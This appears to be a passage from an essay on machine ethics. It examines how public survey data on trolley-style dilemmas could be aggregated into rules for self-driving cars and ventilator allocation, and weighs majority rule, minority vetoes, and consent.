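*Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (Dickinson, 2026) used money instead of pain. Dickinson recruited 301 people who had answered hypothetical trolley dilemmas four to five years earlier. In each of 15 scenarios, they chose whether a trolley should stay on its track or switch to another. The trolley would destroy the $1 bonuses of the participants on the track it took. One scenario later counted for real, and the person deciding it kept their own bonus. People who had consistently saved the larger number in the earlier dilemmas were more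 likely to do so again. When there were bonuses on both tracks, more than 80% always destroyed the smaller number.

That is impressive stability over four years, but a dollar is a small loss, and an experimenter could easily repay it. Dickinson's scoring also presupposes that numbers should prevail, so a designer can't use the data to find out whether they should. Dickinson counts it as an "immoral" omission to leave the lever alone whenever the main track has more bonuses on it, even when pulling the lever would cost someone on the side track their dollar. A participant who left the lever alone because they thought it wrong to take that person's dollar would be in the immoral group.

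### Judging the engineers

Surveys about self-driving cars usually ask what the car should do, but a designer also needs to know what people think she may program it to do. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, compared these two questions in an experiment with 1,002 American adults. In their scenario, a train with no brakes is about to crash and kill the four miners on board. It can be diverted only onto a side rail, where it will kill one other miner. Each participant judged one of four agents.

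| Who participants judged | Diverting the train is permissible | The train should be diverted |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A repair robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| A robot that the company's engineers had programmed | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers, for programming the robot to do it | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Participants judged the engineers more strictly than either the repairman or the robot. The clearest difference was the 13-point gap between the engineers and the robot on what should happen (p = .001). The other comparisons with the engineers were borderline (p = .050 to .058). Most participants still approved in every condition.

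Chen and Xie offer two explanations. Participants may dislike turning a tragic exception into a standing policy, or they may object to giving a machine such a decision at all. In a hospital, putting a doctor in charge of the final decision could help if people object to the machine, but if they object to the policy, they would also object to a written protocol for doctors.

The wording of the question also matters. Of the study's 1,002 participants, 89 thought that diverting the train was impermissible but that it should be diverted anyway. Perhaps they thought that saving four lives was necessary but still wronged the fifth miner. A survey with only one of the two questions would have recorded them as simply for or against diverting the train.

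A designer who wants to predict how people will react to her decision should ask them to judge the engineers, since she is in the same position. But after a crash, people will also judge the car, and they might accept what it did until they learn that somebody had planned it.

### Averaging people's weights

Even stable and well-chosen answers must be combined to produce a rule. In 2018 Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues proposed a way to do this with Moral Machine data. As in Kim and colleagues' model, each feature of an outcome has a weight. They estimate the weights separately for each person and then average them across everyone. The car takes the option that scores highest under the averaged weights.

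Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analysed how this affects a minority. Their model has two groups, and the members within each group all agree. It scales each person's weights to the same overall size, so nobody gains influence by using bigger numbers.

Here is how it could work for refusals. Suppose 70 of 100 people follow the numbers rule. They give each survivor a weight of 1 and an overridden refusal a penalty of 0. The other 30 think that one refusal outweighs ten lives. After scaling, they give each survivor a weight of about 0.10 and a refusal a penalty of about 1.00. The averages are:

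- for each survivor, 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.73
- for each overridden refusal, 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1.00 = 0.30

Dividing 0.30 by 0.73 gives a *w* of about 0.41, so the rule overrides a refusal whenever doing so saves even one more life. The minority wanted to respect refusals until the gain reached ten lives, but the rule respects them only when the expected gain is below 0.41 lives, as it might be when two patients' chances of survival are close.

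That example uses only one kind of dispute. Feffer and colleagues consider every possible pair of outcomes, with all directions of difference equally likely, and find that the minority still wins less than its share. The shortfall grows as the groups disagree about more pairs. By their formula, a 30% minority wins about 28% of the disputes if the groups disagree about a third of all pairs, but only about 13% if they disagree about five-sixths.

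All this assumes that people answer honestly. If the 70 know how the average works, they can exaggerate, for example by reporting a weight of 0.90 for each survivor and a penalty of −0.43 for a refusal, as if overriding people were good in itself. The average penalty is then 0.7 × (−0.43) + 0.3 × 1.00, which is roughly zero, so the refusals no longer count. The minority can exaggerate too, but the majority is large enough to cancel anything the minority reports. Feffer and colleagues prove that if the reports settle where neither group could do better by changing its own, the majority wins every dispute. There may be no such point if the groups have nearly opposite views and are similar in size.

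Most visitors to an internet quiz have little reason to exaggerate their views, but they would have more if a government announced that the results would determine how cars behave. Members of a group would not need to coordinate their exaggeration, as long as they knew the group sizes and roughly where the average lay.

The alternatives also have problems. If designers take the median of each weight, no one person gains by exaggerating, but in the example the median penalty for a refusal is zero, so the minority has no influence on how the rule treats refusals, even if everyone is honest. Picking one person at random and using their weights gives the minority a 30% chance of setting the rule, and nobody gains by lying. But a single draw could decide whether every hospital protects refusals when up to ten lives are at stake or doesn't protect them at all. Feffer and colleagues doubt that better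 voting formulas alone can reconcile conflicting values, and they recommend discussion as well.

### Giving minorities a veto

In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) start by asking which options a group should be able to rule out. Everyone rates the options and says which ones they find acceptable. These answers determine which options get "collective consent", and there may be several or none. The researchers give three reasons for excluding an option: too few people accept it, it burdens a minority disproportionately, or a clearly better option exists.

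To protect minorities, they adapt an idea from the economist Hervé Moulin, who gave each group veto power in proportion to its size. If 100 voters are choosing among ten possible crash rules, 30 of them can block a rule if none of them accepts it and they all prefer more than 70% of the options to it. This means they can block the two rules they like least, however the other 70 vote.

In tests based on kidney-allocation data, this veto let through options that hardly anyone accepted. In 37 of the 60 tests, a simple majority requirement let through at least one option that a minority should have been able to block. Dong and colleagues therefore recommend a version of the veto that compares a group's size with the number of people who accept the option. Suppose the other 70 voters all accept a rule. The 30 can now block it if it is among the four they like least. No option passes unless at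 least half the voters accept it.

This gives the 30 defenders of refusal much more protection than averaging does. If both groups could accept some compromise, such as a high *w*, the procedure might lead them to it. But the protection goes to voters, who may not be the people at risk. The options in the kidney tests were 100 profiles of possible recipients, so a group of voters could have vetoed a kind of patient.

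The procedure also gives a single objector almost no power to block an option. One voter in 100 can block an option only if she prefers more than 99% of the options to it. With ten options that is impossible, because she prefers at most nine of them, or 90%, to her least favourite. A patient who refuses to give up her ventilator may be the only objector.

### A majority cannot consent for her

Dong and colleagues write in a footnote that readers may replace "consent" with "approval" without misunderstanding them. The difference may be slight when choosing what a chatbot is allowed to say, but it is crucial when someone refuses to accept a decision that would kill them.

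A patient's neighbours cannot waive her claim to a ventilator, just as they cannot consent to surgery on her behalf. If 99% of them approve of taking the machine from her, they are judging that the hospital may act without her consent. They may be right, but she has still refused. A hospital that reported "99% consent" would be using "consent" to mean other people's approval as well as the patient's own agreement.

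A defender of majority rule can answer that democracies often bind people who object, as they do with traffic regulations, and that a legislature might similarly have the authority to settle how hospitals share ventilators. This is a serious argument, but it depends on the authority of a fair public procedure, which an online survey lacks. Its participants did not know they were making law, nobody could challenge the result in court, and the people most at risk may not have taken part.

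Suppose the patient herself said in a survey last year that hospitals should save the most lives. This weakens any complaint that the rule is unfair, since she supported it when she didn't know whom it would harm. But she was giving an opinion about a policy, possibly in under a minute, and nobody asked whether she would give up her own place. Staff should not treat her answer as agreement to give it up.

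### Testing public opinion against moral theories

Savulescu and colleagues have the best case for using the data anyway. Their method, Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice, adapts John Rawls's idea of adjusting moral principles and judgements about cases until they fit together. It works in stages:

- Researchers screen the public's answers, removing those that depend on wording, mood or misunderstanding, and check that the sample represents the population.
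- Citizens' juries discuss the issues where possible.
- Policymakers, with ethicists, lawyers and other experts, compare the remaining judgements with several moral theories.
- A judgement gains weight the more theories support it. If all or most reasonable theories reject it, policymakers should ignore it, however popular it is.

Savulescu and colleagues compare the public preferences in the Moral Machine results with utilitarianism, Kantian ethics and contractualism. The slight preference for saving women over men conflicts with all three. The preference for saving more people has better support, since utilitarians accept it and so would people choosing behind a veil of ignorance. On the strict Kantian reading they consider, each person should get an equal chance, but hardly anyone in the Intensive Care Lifeboat survey wanted that. They therefore conclude that there is a strong case for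 letting the number of people saved shape policy.

They screen the Moral Machine data fairly leniently. They argue that its huge size makes up for a self-selected sample with many young men, and that written and pictorial versions gave the same results. Frank and colleagues' findings suggest also checking whether people would answer differently if they had more time or imagined themselves as pedestrians.

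John Harris, who devised the survival lottery, would exclude such data altogether. He called the Moral Machine's work "useless" and found it outrageous that mere preferences might decide who is spared. Some of the best evidence for his side is that large majorities once accepted the subordination of women. Savulescu and colleagues agree that a preference for saving one's own ethnic group should count for nothing, however many people share it. But they reply that the alternative is also biased, because moral theories rest partly on the intuitions of a few philosophers, whose backgrounds are unusual and whose judgements also shift with wording. They argue that ignoring the public could replace the tyranny of the majority with "the tyranny of the unusual few".

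Savulescu and colleagues do not apply the method to refusals, where the result would depend on who chose the theories. A utilitarian would count a refusal only for its effects, such as fear or lost trust. A Kantian would forbid using the person without her consent. People behind a veil of ignorance might well reject a veto that raised everyone's risk of death. Two of the three theories would then allow the hospital to take the ventilator, but the balance could change if policymakers added Thomson's and Nozick's theories of rights.

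The method also gives public opinion its largest role where reasonable theories disagree, which is where a patient who refuses to give up her ventilator may most need protection from it. If she has a right to keep the ventilator, part of the point of the right is that she keeps it even when most people would prefer otherwise, so their preference cannot show that she lacks the right. Savulescu and colleagues could fairly answer that someone has to decide whether she has it, and that judges and philosophers can be wrong too. But a judge has to give reasons that she can dispute, which a poll result does not provide.

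Designers can still use the public's judgements where no such right is at stake. If the hospital owes a patient only a fair chance at a ventilator, designers have to weigh her wish to keep one against other people's wishes. A well-run survey is probably a better guide to how much her wish should count than one engineer's guess.
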